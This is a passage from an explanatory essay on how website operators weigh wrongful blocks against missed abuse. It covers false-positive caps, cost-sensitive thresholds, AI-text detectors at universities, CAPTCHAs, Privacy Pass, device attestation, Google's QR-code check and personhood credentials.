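With 10% abuse, *x* is one-ninth of (1 − *y*), and with 40% abuse it is two-thirds of (1 − *y*). The same *x* and *y* satisfy both equations only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means the scores separate abusers from innocent people perfectly. If the base rates differ, any imperfect score fails at least one of the three conditions.

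Neither result prevents an operator from applying the same limit on false accusations to every group, but the operator has to give up something else, such as flags that are equally reliable across groups. If the filter flags 1% of innocent people and catches 80% of abusers in both groups, its flags are right about 90% of the time in the group with less abuse and 98% of the time in the other. Supporters of a limit prefer this trade-off because innocent people in both groups face the same risk of being flagged. It also means that a reviewer should be slower to trust a flag against someone from the group with less abuse.

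A higher flag rate for one group doesn't by itself show that a detector is exceeding the cap on false accusations for that group. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme that banned AI-written essays. In the 2025 cycle, it flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. It flagged almost nobody in the three cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT, and Isley and colleagues found no evidence that its false-positive rate was higher for international applicants. With so few false positives to compare, they could have missed a small difference, but most of the 2025 gap probably reflects greater use of AI by international applicants.

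The choice between the two ideas of fairness makes a large difference for these applicants. If the flagged shares are the true rates of AI use, a detector with the same precision and detection rate for both groups would flag innocent international applicants 3.6 times as often as innocent domestic ones.

Operators often can't tell which group a user belongs to. They may not know an essay writer's first language, for example, or how many households share an internet address. They therefore can't set a separate threshold for each group, and doing so would also invite abusers to claim membership of the group with the most lenient one. But an operator can still use a single threshold strict enough to protect the group at greatest risk, and it needs to know group membership only for a test sample, perhaps of volunteers. The filter then catches fewer abusers in every group. The operator also needs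 hundreds of innocent cases from each group it wants to protect, and there is no guarantee for groups it hasn't tested.

### Universities that switched detectors off

Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, added an AI detector in April 2023. The company said it would rather miss some questionable material than falsely accuse someone, according to the University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors*. Turnitin claimed a false-positive rate of 1%, so it had in effect already chosen the limit for universities.

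Several universities decided that Turnitin's claimed false-positive rate of 1% was too high, or didn't believe it. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) notes that the university submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so a 1% rate could have meant about 750 wrongly labelled papers. Montclair State University's *Automatic Detection of AI Writing* records a similar decision in November 2023, also over false positives. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites unreliability and bias against students whose first language isn't English. *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) reports that some South African universities have dropped detectors and one never adopted them. Arcadia University also let its contract lapse in 2026, but largely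 because new terms allowed Turnitin to train its AI on student papers.

Washington State University cancelled its detector in February 2026. In a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, vice provost Davis (2026) notes that Turnitin had analysed 148,547 of the university's assessments in one term. Davis calculates that, at a 1% false-positive rate, almost 1,485 of these were probably wrongly flagged. That estimate is a little too high for a 1% rate, because the rate applies only to human-written work. If students had used AI for a fifth of the assessments, about 1,190 would have been wrongly flagged. But the memo gives Turnitin's claimed rate as 1–2%, and a 2% rate would double the number of wrong flags.

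A student's risk also grows over a degree. Someone who submits 40 pieces of honest work, each with an independent 1% risk, has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful flag. Keeping the risk for the whole degree to 1% would require a cap of about 0.025% per piece, and confirming that a detector meets this cap would require testing it on about 12,000 human-written texts without a false flag. In practice, the errors probably affect some students repeatedly.

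Davis also reports that a third of the university's AI-related hearing cases between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted a detector result with no other evidence. Instructors were therefore bringing charges based only on detector results, although the university forbade this. The one-third figure isn't a false-positive rate, since some of those students may have used AI.

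Faculty objected to losing the detector. According to a post in Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), some instructors used a flag only as a reason to look further, for instance by comparing an essay with the student's earlier work. The post describes unauthorised AI use as widespread and notes that online, writing-heavy courses can't easily switch to in-person assessment. It also includes a request for the data behind the claim that students were increasingly distressed.

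Switching off detection software doesn't stop people from suspecting AI. Davis's memo cites research in which even human experts had false-positive rates of 4% or more, worse than Turnitin's claimed rate. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied never used a detector on applications, but its admissions staff gave lower ratings to essays they thought were AI-written, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for writing quality. In a test where about half the essays were AI-generated, GPTZero classed as AI-written only 67.8% of the essays that staff suspected. If GPTZero was mostly right, people wrote many of the other suspected essays without much help from AI. Nobody had set a cap on this kind of error, and the applicants would never have learned of it.

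A limit on false accusations has to cover the instructor's judgement as well as the software. A university could hold instructors to the same standard by mixing essays written under supervision into a sample and counting how many of those the instructors wrongly suspect. Until it does, it can't tell whether switching off a detector has reduced false accusations or only made them harder to count.

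### When abuse keeps growing

The main objection to a fixed cap is that missed abuse grows with volume. In the earlier sign-up example, 50 of 1,000 abusers got past the filter. At the same rate, 4,950 of 99,000 abusers would get past it. If abusers also became harder to distinguish from innocent users, a filter held to the 1% cap might catch only 80% of them, and 19,800 would get through. Missed abuse can also harm innocent people, as it already does readers of overloaded archives and students on full waiting lists.

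Supporters can reply that the operator has other options. Vanderbilt suggests in-class writing, which reduces cheating without accusing anyone, and curl discouraged invented bug reports by ending its bounty. An operator can also set a strict cap for bans and a looser one for brief delays, and rely more on delays as abuse grows. In-class writing doesn't suit an online course, though, and even a short delay is a burden if every site imposes one.

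The reply is weakest when the service would otherwise close. If a small archive can stay online only by blocking more innocent readers than the limit allows, enforcing the limit shuts out every reader. A supporter could allow an exception for such emergencies, but the limit would then depend on the amount of abuse, which a fixed limit is meant to prevent. A university deciding whether to charge a student with cheating is rarely in that position. Missed cheating is unfair to honest students and devalues their degrees, but the university can keep teaching while it finds a better way to set assignments.

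## The case for weighing the total harm of both errors

Supporters of strict filters put stopping abuse first, while supporters of a fixed limit put protecting innocent people first. A third view gives neither goal automatic priority. It holds that wrongful blocks and missed abusers both do harm, and that the operator should set the threshold where the total expected harm is lowest. How much worse one error is than the other depends on the case.

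### Deriving the threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the rule for software that sorts cases into two classes when the two possible mistakes differ in cost. Let *p* be the probability that a visitor is abusive, given everything the operator can observe. Let C_FP be the extra harm from blocking an innocent visitor instead of admitting them, and C_FN the extra harm from admitting an abuser instead of blocking them. Blocking this visitor has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and admitting them has an expected harm of *p* × C_FN. The operator should block when admitting would do more harm:

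*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which rearranges to *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors do equal harm, the operator should block anyone who is more likely than not to be abusive. If a false positive is ten times as harmful as a false negative, the threshold for blocking rises to a 10/11 probability of abuse, or about 91%, the same figure that Blackstone's ratio gives.

If a missed abuser does more harm than a wrongful block, the threshold for blocking falls below 50%, and the operator should block some people who are probably innocent. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudster gains it $20, approving an honest payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment once the chance of fraud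 passes about 23%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%. Of the customers it refuses just above the second threshold, about 96% are honest.

An operator only has to decide how many wrongful blocks are as bad as one missed abuser, because only the ratio between the two harms matters. Supporters of this view add that any operator with a threshold has already made that decision, perhaps without noticing. In the earlier sign-up example, moving to the strict setting caught 40 more abusers and blocked 3,960 more innocent people, so the move is worthwhile only if one missed abuser is worse than 99 wrongful blocks.

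### How the base rate enters

The probability *p* combines two things, the visitor's own traits and the amount of abuse on the site. Writing the rule in terms of likelihood ratios separates them. The operator should block a visitor whose traits have a likelihood ratio above

(C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

If a false positive is ten times as harmful as a false negative, the required ratio is 990 when 1% of sign-ups are abusive, 40 at 20% and 10 at 50%.

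The same requirement determines which of the three sign-up settings to use. The loose setting caught 80% of abusers and flagged 0.2% of innocent users, the middle one 95% and 1%, and the strict one 99% and 5%. Flags at the loose setting have a ratio of 400. The middle setting flags a further 15% of abusers and 0.8% of innocent users, so its extra flags have a ratio of only about 19. The strict setting adds another 4% of each group, so its extra flags have a ratio of 1 and are no evidence of abuse. In the table, which covers 100,000 sign-ups, a missed abuser counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful block as ten.

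| Share of sign-ups that are abusive | Required ratio | Best setting | Innocent person's risk | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | Block nobody | 0% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 190 | Loose | 0.2% | 2,900 |
| 20% | 40 | Loose | 0.2% | 5,600 |
| 50% | 10 | Middle | 1% | 7,500 |

At 1% abuse, this rule is more lenient than a 1% policy cap would require, because even the best available flags would do more harm than good. The rule also shows why an operator should not judge a setting by its average flag. At 20% abuse, flags at the middle setting have an average ratio of 95, well above the required 40, but the operator would do better to drop the weakest of them and use the loose setting.

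### Blocked because of strangers

Suppose a woman uses a privacy tool, and her traits are 50 times more common among abusers than among innocent users. If 1% of users are abusers, the probability that she is one is about 34%, and the operator admits her. If 20% are abusers, the probability is about 93%, and the operator blocks her, even though nothing about her has changed. The decision switches when one in six users is an abuser.

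Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that base rates and the harms assigned to errors are interchangeable in this rule. Doubling the number of abusers has the same effect on the threshold as halving the harm assigned to a false positive. A rise from 1% to 20% abuse multiplies the number of abusers per innocent user by nearly 25. The operator therefore treats the woman as it would if abuse were still at 1% but it considered blocking her only about a twenty-fifth as harmful.

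Supporters accept this result because they compare the total harm from each error. Suppose 25% of abusers and 0.5% of innocent users have her traits, and a wrongful block counts as ten times as harmful as a missed abuser. Among 100,000 users, at 1% abuse, blocking everyone with those traits would stop 250 abusers and 495 innocent people, preventing 250 units of harm and causing 4,950. At 20% abuse, it would stop 5,000 abusers and 400 innocent people, preventing 5,000 units and causing 4,000. Some of the prevented harm would otherwise have fallen on other innocent users, such as readers who can't reach an overloaded archive.

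Critics call this punishment for other people's acts. The 400 people did not raise the base rate and cannot lower it, and blocking them mostly benefits others. A supporter might compare the block to quarantine, which also confines healthy people, and does so more readily in an epidemic. But quarantine normally ends after a known period and the people in it know why they are there, whereas someone blocked by a website often doesn't know the reason or how long the block will last.

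Some blocks are more like punishments than others, and the rule can allow for this by giving more weight to the harm of a false charge. If a false cheating charge is 100 times as harmful as a missed cheat, a university where 20% of students cheat would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 400, and one where 50% cheat would need a ratio of 100. This would protect most students. Supporters of a fixed limit would still disagree, because the required ratio falls as cheating spreads. They think an innocent person is entitled to a certain level of protection, while supporters of weighing harms think the person is entitled only to have their loss counted in full.

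The calculation also assumes that the mix of traits among innocent users and among abusers stays the same as abuse grows. If many more innocent people start using privacy tools, and the share of innocent people with the woman's traits rises from 0.5% to 1%, her ratio falls to 25 and the operator should admit her even at 20% abuse. An operator that doesn't remeasure the ratio will keep blocking her.

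### An early version for internet addresses

Network engineers applied this kind of weighing to blocklists long before generative AI. *Optimal Filtering of Malicious IP Sources* (Soldo, Markopoulou and Argyraki, 2008) addresses the problem that a router can hold far fewer filters than there are addresses attacking a large network. The operator therefore has to use single filters to block whole ranges of neighbouring addresses, some of which are innocent.

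For each range *r*, let *g* be the total weight of the innocent addresses in it and *b* the total weight of the malicious ones. The weights may reflect how much traffic an address sends or how much the operator cares about it. The operator then chooses which ranges to block so as to minimise

Σ (*g*ᵣ − *b*ᵣ), summed over the blocked ranges

without using more filters than the router can hold. A range is worth a filter only if the malicious weight in it exceeds the innocent weight. Soldo and colleagues found an efficient method for the best choice, which works upwards from single addresses to larger and larger ranges.

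The method was tested on lists of attacking addresses from 61 days of firewall logs, with simulated innocent traffic. On the list with the most scattered attackers, blocking bad addresses only where it was worth the collateral damage left 10% of them unblocked and caused 60% less collateral damage than blocking them all. Blocking that last 10% would therefore have caused most of the harm to innocent addresses. The reduction is striking because the test gave one bad address at least as much weight as 1,024 good ones.

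Soldo and colleagues assumed that the list of attackers was accurate and treated each address as either good or bad, which doesn't work for shared addresses. They also left the weights to the operator. They suggest that an internet provider could base them on the money it gains or loses by blocking an address, and give large weights to its important customers.

### Harm that operators do not pay for

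Weights based on revenue leave out most of what a blocked person loses. The $20 in Elkan's example is what annoying a customer costs the bank. It doesn't include the customer's trouble when the card fails at a hotel desk.

Suppose a website loses $10 when it turns away a customer and $10 when it admits an abuser. If it counts only its own losses, it will block anyone who is more than 50% likely to be abusive. But if each wrongly blocked customer also loses access worth $90 to them, the full cost of a false positive is $100, and the threshold should be about 91%. If 20% of visitors are abusive, the website would block people for traits with a likelihood ratio of 4 when it should require 40. Competition corrects part of this error because customers who can go to a rival take their money with them, but visitors who pay nothing don't have this influence.

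The problem is worse when one organisation compiles a blocklist and another uses it. Goodell (2022), in *The Forgotten Preconditions for a Well-Functioning Internet*, argues that neither is accountable to the people it shuts out. For years, SORBS, an Australian blocklist that many email servers consulted, removed a listed server only after its operator donated to charity. Goodell writes that people who share IP addresses, especially those who rely on anonymity networks, lose access to much of the internet, and that the internet's design lets companies profit by imposing "diffuse, often imperceptible costs" on a broad set of users. Goodell argues from examples and does not estimate the size of the harm.

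Operators can undercount the harm of missed abuse too. A free email provider may lose nothing when a fraudster it lets in takes people's savings, so it may be too lenient. With scraping or junk bug reports, however, the operator bears much of the harm itself, through server bills and wasted hours. It has good reason to count that harm, so its likely error is setting a threshold that is too strict.

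### When the same person fails every check

An operator that weighs only its own two errors also overlooks the effect of other operators' filters. Fifty independent filters, each with a 1% false-positive rate as in the earlier example, would stop 39.5% of innocent people at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If all 50 sites instead used one vendor that gave each person the same verdict everywhere, only 1% of innocent people would be stopped, but they would be shut out of all 50 sites.

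Among 100,000 innocent people, there are about 50,000 wrongful blocks whether sites run independent checks or all use one vendor. With independent checks, the blocks fall on about 39,500 people, of whom only about 1,400 are blocked three times or more. With one vendor, 1,000 people are blocked 50 times each. A simple sum of harms counts the two outcomes as equal, which is hard to believe, because someone blocked by one shop can use another unless every shop has blocked them. The harm of a false positive at one site therefore depends on how many other sites have blocked the same person, which no single operator can see.

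Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose measuring how much failures concentrate on the same people by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share who would if the failures were independent. For two sites with 1% false-positive rates, independence would leave 0.01% of innocent people blocked by both. If the sites share a vendor and the same 1% fail at each, the measure is 100. In their experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed more of the same people. Building different systems on the same underlying AI model gave mixed results, depending on how the developers adapted the model.

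The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the vendor's models then recommended them or not for each position. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% (about 21) were recommended for none, more than chance would produce. This sample is small, but the excess also appeared among people who applied for other numbers of positions. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, which did not all screen through one vendor, the rejections were consistent with firms deciding independently.

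The vendor also reran its models on a sample of applicants. An applicant would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. But even the least successful of the 939 applicants with results passed 52 of the 495 models. The vendor had trained a separate model for each client's role, and this variety seems to have given everyone some chance.

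Hiring is only an analogy, since employers must reject most applicants and many of the rejections are correct. Abuse filtering could well be more uniform than hiring. Goodell describes a service from Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites. The service rates addresses by their behaviour across Akamai's network and lets customers block those with poor ratings. A website could reduce the risk of repeating others' mistakes by requiring some evidence of its own before blocking anyone on a shared rating.

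### Responses short of a block

The derivation so far gave the operator two choices, but operators usually have more. They can delay a suspicious visitor, set a challenge, limit what a new account can do, or ask a member of staff to check. Each option harms an innocent person less than a block does, so it lowers C_FP. The routers in the 2008 study had no good option of this kind. Soldo and colleagues considered slowing traffic from an address range instead of blocking it, but rejected the idea partly because it needed more processing.

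Suppose a challenge does harm *c* to an innocent visitor and stops a share *s* of abusers. It is better than admitting the visitor freely when

*p* × *s* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × *c*

A missed abuser still causes one unit of harm, and blocking an innocent person causes ten. If a challenge causes an innocent person 0.1 units of harm and stops 60% of abusers, the operator should admit anyone with less than about a 14% chance of being abusive, block anyone above about 96%, and challenge everyone in between. The woman with the privacy tool now gets a challenge at both 1% and 20% abuse, which leaves her slightly worse off at 1% and much better off at 20%.

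Milder responses, such as challenges, spare some people a block, but they also make it reasonable to bother far more people. If 20% of visitors are abusive, that rate alone is enough to justify challenging a visitor about whom the operator knows nothing, so the operator would end up challenging nearly everybody.

*Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) measured how long users spend on Google's reCAPTCHA, a common challenge that starts with a checkbox and gives some people a picture puzzle as well. The researchers added it to a university's account pages for about 13 months without telling users that it was part of a study. Users took 3.5 seconds on average across 9,141 tests, which included repeated attempts by many of the 3,625 identified users. The average was 1.9 seconds for the checkbox alone and 10.3 seconds when there was a picture puzzle. In a follow-up survey, 40% found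 the picture version annoying.

The wider public would probably take longer, because most of the users were students, many of them studying computing. Searles and colleagues also estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA since its early years, worth $6.1 billion at roughly the US minimum wage. That total is rough because it assumes a constant 100 million tests a day, based on a figure from 2010. For one person, even 50 picture puzzles would take less than nine minutes, so the time alone is a much smaller harm than losing access to 50 sites.

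The average understates the harm to people who often fail the test. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), which proposes a rival test, reports a small trial in which ordinary users passed reCAPTCHA on 82.5% of attempts. People with impaired vision passed on 70.6% of attempts with glasses and 48.4% without, and those without glasses took about 20 seconds on average. If a site locked people out after three failures and each attempt were independent, it would lock out about 0.5% of ordinary users and 14% of visually impaired users without glasses. If a lockout counted as ten units, the average harm to each person in the second group would be 1.4 units, more than the harm of admitting an abuser. Language can matter too. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), a survey of these tests, cites earlier research in which users outside the United States typically took longer on English-language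 versions.

A challenge is worth even a small burden on users only if it stops abusers. Searles and colleagues conclude that automated attacks pass reCAPTCHA so easily that it provides no real security. If they are right, *s* is close to zero, and the operator should drop the challenge however little of users' time it takes.

Human review doesn't require anyone to solve a puzzle, but its cost grows with the number of flags. At the middle setting in the sign-up example, the filter makes 1,940 flags when 1% of sign-ups are abusive. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, staff need about 323 hours and could rescue up to 990 innocent people, or about three an hour. At 20% abuse, the 19,800 flags take 3,300 hours to review and include only 800 innocent people, or about one for every four hours of work. An operator that weighs costs may therefore stop reviewing flags as abuse grows, which is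 also when the rule starts to block people like the woman with the privacy tool.

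## The case for asking users to prove they are human

Supporters of strict filters, fixed limits and weighing harms disagree about where to set the threshold, but they all accept that the operator has to guess who is abusive. A fourth view is that operators should guess less and let users prove they are human. If innocent users can present something that abusers would struggle to obtain in bulk, the operator can tell the two groups apart more easily, and can block fewer innocent users while also letting fewer abusers through.

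The proof needn't reveal the user's name. Cloudflare notes that filters now rely on signals people send unintentionally, such as IP addresses and browser details, and that websites can use the same signals to track them. Sending a proof is a deliberate step, so the user can see the request and refuse it. Proofs vary widely in what they establish. One may show only that somebody passed a test, another that a phone is genuine, and another that its holder is a real person who has enrolled only once.

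### Privacy Pass tokens

Privacy Pass lets a visitor pass a test and use the result later on other websites, without any of them learning who the visitor is. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, traces it to the needs of people on Tor, an anonymity network, whom websites challenged again and again. It works as follows:

1. The visitor passes a check, such as a puzzle, and the party that ran the check vouches for them to an issuer.
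2. The visitor's browser picks a random number, disguises it and sends the disguised version to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number and sends it back.
4. The browser removes the disguise. It now holds the original number with a valid signature, and the two together form a token.
5. When a website asks for a token, the browser hands one over. The site checks the signature with the issuer's public key and accepts each token only once.

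Cryptographers call the disguise "blinding". In one version, the issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by *N*, and the issuer chooses *d* so that raising a number to the power *d* and then to the power *e* gives the original number. To get a token for the number *m*, the browser picks a random *r* and sends *m* × *r*ᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power *d*, which gives *m*ᵈ × *r*. The browser divides by *r* to get the signature, *m*ᵈ.

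Take *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, with *m* = 5 and *r* = 2. The browser sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. The issuer returns 7⁷, which leaves 28, and the browser halves it to get 14. The website checks that 14³ leaves 5, and it does. The issuer has seen 7 and 28, while the website sees 5 and 14. Comparing notes doesn't help them, because some other choice of *r* would have turned another visitor's token into the same 7. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.)

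Cloudflare has accepted these tokens since 2019 and handles billions a day, mostly for services that relay people's traffic to protect their privacy. Users of these services share IP addresses, so they probably benefit more than most from a way to bypass filters based on those addresses.

The mathematics hides only the link between issuing a token and spending it. A site may still recognise a visitor by their address, cookies or timing. The anonymity also makes misbehaviour hard to stop. If an issuer hands out 100 tokens and the holder abuses the first two, the issuer can't cancel the other 98. Cloudflare is helping to develop replacements, including one that would let users prove a good history with a service without revealing which user they are. Tokens are also only as reliable as the check used to issue them, because a bot that can solve the puzzle gets tokens too.

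### Vouching for the device

Device attestation replaces the puzzle with a statement from the visitor's hardware. A protected part of the processor holds a key that the owner can't change. On a server's request, this part uses the key to sign a description of the device and its software, which the server then accepts or rejects. The owner can't choose which facts the description includes, as Doctorow (2026) explains in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

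Apple combines attestation with Privacy Pass. Apple confirms that the device is genuine, an issuer signs a blinded token, and the website can check only that the token is valid. The owner of an Apple device can skip the puzzle without identifying their device to the site. On Android, apps can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether a phone runs software that Google has certified.

A fraudster can buy many genuine phones, so attestation makes each fake identity more expensive but is weak evidence that a phone's owner is honest. Meanwhile, honest people who have replaced their phone's software fail the check. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, fails Play Integrity's stricter checks, and Keverenge's *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (2026) reports that GrapheneOS users therefore can't pay with Google Wallet. Consumer Rights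 Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) describes car owners on GrapheneOS who lost the use of Volkswagen's official app. The company told them that it relied on "certified Android standards".

In 2023 Google proposed extending attestation to ordinary web browsing, under the name Web Environment Integrity, but dropped the plan after a public outcry. Doctorow sees Google's latest check as a revival of the same idea.

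### Google's QR-code check

On April 22, 2026, Google launched Fraud Defense, a successor to its reCAPTCHA tests that included a new challenge. Zhen (2026), a product manager at the company, writes in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* that the challenge is meant to make automated fraud "economically unviable" and that most users should never notice the wider system.

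A visitor who gets the new challenge scans an on-screen QR code with a phone. On Android, they then press a button to confirm, and the phone runs the check in the protected part of its processor. People already browsing on a phone get a button instead of a code, according to Google Cloud's documentation. Google involves a second device because automation or click farms, where workers are paid to pass tests, can sometimes get past picture and audio puzzles.

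An Android phone needs version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play Services, according to Google's support page. Most Android phones include this background software, but privacy-focused versions of Android often leave it out. The requirement is older than the launch. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, found an archived copy of the page from October 2025 that listed the required version as 25.39.30.

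An Android owner who avoids Google has to install Play Services to run the check, but an iPhone owner can run it through an App Clip, a small Google program that opens briefly without a full installation. Google's support page lists iOS 15 and later as supported, though phones on versions before 16.4 need a reCAPTCHA app. Google's developer documentation gives iOS 16 as the minimum.

Early coverage suggested that phones without Play Services would be shut out. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) reported in May that they would fail verification by default. A user's post on the GrapheneOS forum, *reCAPTCHA update adds mobile verification requiring Google Play Services*, said that people with such phones would be sent to the support page, and that desktop users would also need a suitable phone.

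The support page now describes the check as experimental and tells people who can't complete it to click for a visual or audio puzzle instead. An earlier version had no such notice. Use also seems limited so far. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* listed the QR challenge as part of a preview on July 24, and a site has to ask Google for access, according to Google Cloud's *Configure challenge policies*. For now, people without Play Services should still be able to get in, with some inconvenience.

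GrapheneOS objects mainly to the hardware attestation it expects Google to add to the check later. Its statement, *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops*, concedes that the check currently works on GrapheneOS if the user installs Google Play in a sandbox, which restricts what the software can access. But it calls Google's power to require an approved phone across much of the web "enormously anti-competitive". It also disputes the security case, saying that Play Integrity accepts phones that have had no security patches for ten years but rejects GrapheneOS, whose integrity a service could verify through Android's own attestation system.

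Other Google-free systems have fewer options. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* suggests microG, which imitates Play Services, as a possible workaround. The system /e/OS includes microG, but the makers of LineageOS refuse to include it because it needs apps to accept a forged signature, which can be a security risk. LineageOS users can still add it themselves.

Abusers can also choose the puzzles offered to these users, so the QR code adds little security if the puzzles are easy. Removing the puzzles would lock out everyone without an approved phone. Google could make them harder or allow fewer attempts, but this would burden people who have no other option, including those with poor eyesight.

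Google is also trying a webcam test, which has the same fallback. It asks people to wave or make other gestures and maps 21 points on the hand. In *Google wants you to prove you're human*, McNeal (2026) reports that testers fooled it with a stock image of someone waving.

### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that users prove they are human, instead of proving something about their device. A person enrols with an issuer, which could be a government or another trusted body, by showing evidence linked to the offline world, such as a passport or a tax number. The issuer checks that it hasn't enrolled this person before and sends a credential to their device. The issuer also sets an expiry date or rechecks the holder from time to time, which makes a stolen credential less useful.

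To use the credential, the device sends a website a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The device can also give the site a pseudonym, for instance by feeding a secret in the credential and the site's name into a function that nobody can reverse. Each person then keeps the same pseudonym within a site but has a different one on each site. Adler and colleagues require that sites can't link these pseudonyms even if they cooperate with the issuer.

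Unlike Privacy Pass tokens, this lets a site limit each person to one account and stop anyone it bans from returning under a new name. Bans failed at curl because a reporter could open another account the next day. A credential would have prevented that without requiring anyone to give a real name.

Credentials that limit each person to one account would reduce mistakes at sign-up, but they would also make wrongful bans permanent. Someone whom a site wrongly bans today can often start again with another email address. Under a one-account limit they couldn't, so a site that adopts credentials ought to require stronger evidence before it bans anyone.

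Proof of personhood also can't stop some kinds of abuse. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay is a real person, and so is an author who submits one to a magazine. Porcelli accepts that a page a person vouches for may still be machine-written. Credentials help against abuse that relies on many fake users, such as bulk sign-ups and large networks of social media accounts, but they can't replace an AI-text detector.

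The proposal assumes that AI can't pass as a person offline and can't break strong cryptography. The second assumption has to hold for as long as the credentials are in use, because anyone who could forge an issuer's signature could create credentials for any number of people who don't exist.

World ID is the best-known system of this kind in use, though it depends on biometrics, which Adler and colleagues don't require. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises, and the system checks privately that they haven't enrolled before. *BioBind* (2026) describes two ways to confirm later that the holder is still the person who enrolled. One compares faces on the user's phone. The other, still a draft, compares them in a sealed cloud computer that handles the raw images.

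Porcelli cites World's own count of about 18 million people enrolled in World ID. That is roughly one person in 450 worldwide, so a general website that required World ID would turn away almost all its innocent visitors.

Growth would bring a different problem. The system has to compare each newcomer's irises with those of everyone already enrolled, so for any fixed error rate, the risk of a false match grows with the number of people enrolled. Suppose, as an invented example, that the system confuses two people once in a trillion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, a newcomer has about a one in 55,000 chance of a false match. With eight billion, the chance is 0.8%, and by then the system would have wrongly rejected tens of millions of honest people as already enrolled.

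### People whose software browses for them

Requiring users to prove they are human also hinders people who use an AI agent to browse for them. Google's challenge is meant to do this. Zhen describes it as asking for "humans to be in the loop". That seems reasonable before a risky payment, but for a routine errand, having to find a phone and scan a code removes much of the point of using an agent.

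Cloudflare argued in April 2026 that sites should focus on whether traffic is part of an attack, or whether a crawler sends back enough visitors to justify its load, rather than on whether a visitor is a bot or a human. In its view, large crawlers should identify themselves by signing their requests, as OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business already do for traffic from their platforms. Personal assistants each make few requests and act for someone who expects privacy, so they could carry the same anonymous proofs as a person's browser, and a site could limit each holder's usage.

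The other proposals also allow agents. Adler and colleagues would let a credential holder show that an assistant acts for a real person, and Porcelli would count a program's visits against its owner's quota. Under either rule, the man whose assistant buys concert tickets gets access, but he can't send a thousand assistants and have each count as a separate customer.

A limit on behaviour won't satisfy every operator. A newspaper that depends on advertising loses money when an assistant stays within the limit, fetches one article and summarises it for a user. Cloudflare recognises that such a site wants to know that somebody saw the advertisements, which a rate limit can't establish. It also admits that no widely deployed system yet lets a user be both anonymous and accountable. Cloudflare warns that sites that can't control anonymous traffic may require an account before showing anything.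 This is plausible, although Cloudflare would gain if sites adopted its approach, because it sells bot protection and operates Privacy Pass.

### People without a proof

The harm to people who can't prove they are human depends heavily on whether the site requires proof. In the earlier example, a site had 99,000 innocent sign-ups and 1,000 abusive ones, and its filter wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent ones, or 990. If 90% of the innocent people have a proof and no abuser does, requiring one turns away 9,900 innocent people, ten times as many as the filter did. If the site uses the proof only to let people skip the filter, 89,100 innocent people go straight through and the filter wrongly flags about 99 of the rest, down from 990.

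Even the voluntary version can hurt people without a proof. Abusers were one in 100 of all sign-ups, but they are about one in 11 of those who still face the filter. An operator who counts a wrongful block as ten times as harmful as a missed abuser would have blocked nobody before. Now the likelihood ratio the operator requires to block someone falls from 990 to 99, so the operator would use the loose filter. An innocent person without a proof then has a 0.2% risk of being blocked, up from zero, and the risk may rise further as more people enrol. A fixed cap on false positives would at least limit this risk.

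Some of these people don't own a suitable phone, which Google's QR code requires even of desktop users. Others lack a passport or tax number. Others could enrol but don't want to, perhaps because they can't replace an iris if its data leaks, or because they live under a government they fear. People who avoid Google's software or hide their addresses are especially likely to refuse, and ordinary filters already treat many of them as suspicious. Asking for proof may therefore help least among the people who are most often wrongly blocked. There seems to be no public count of the people who fail Google's new check or can't attempt it.

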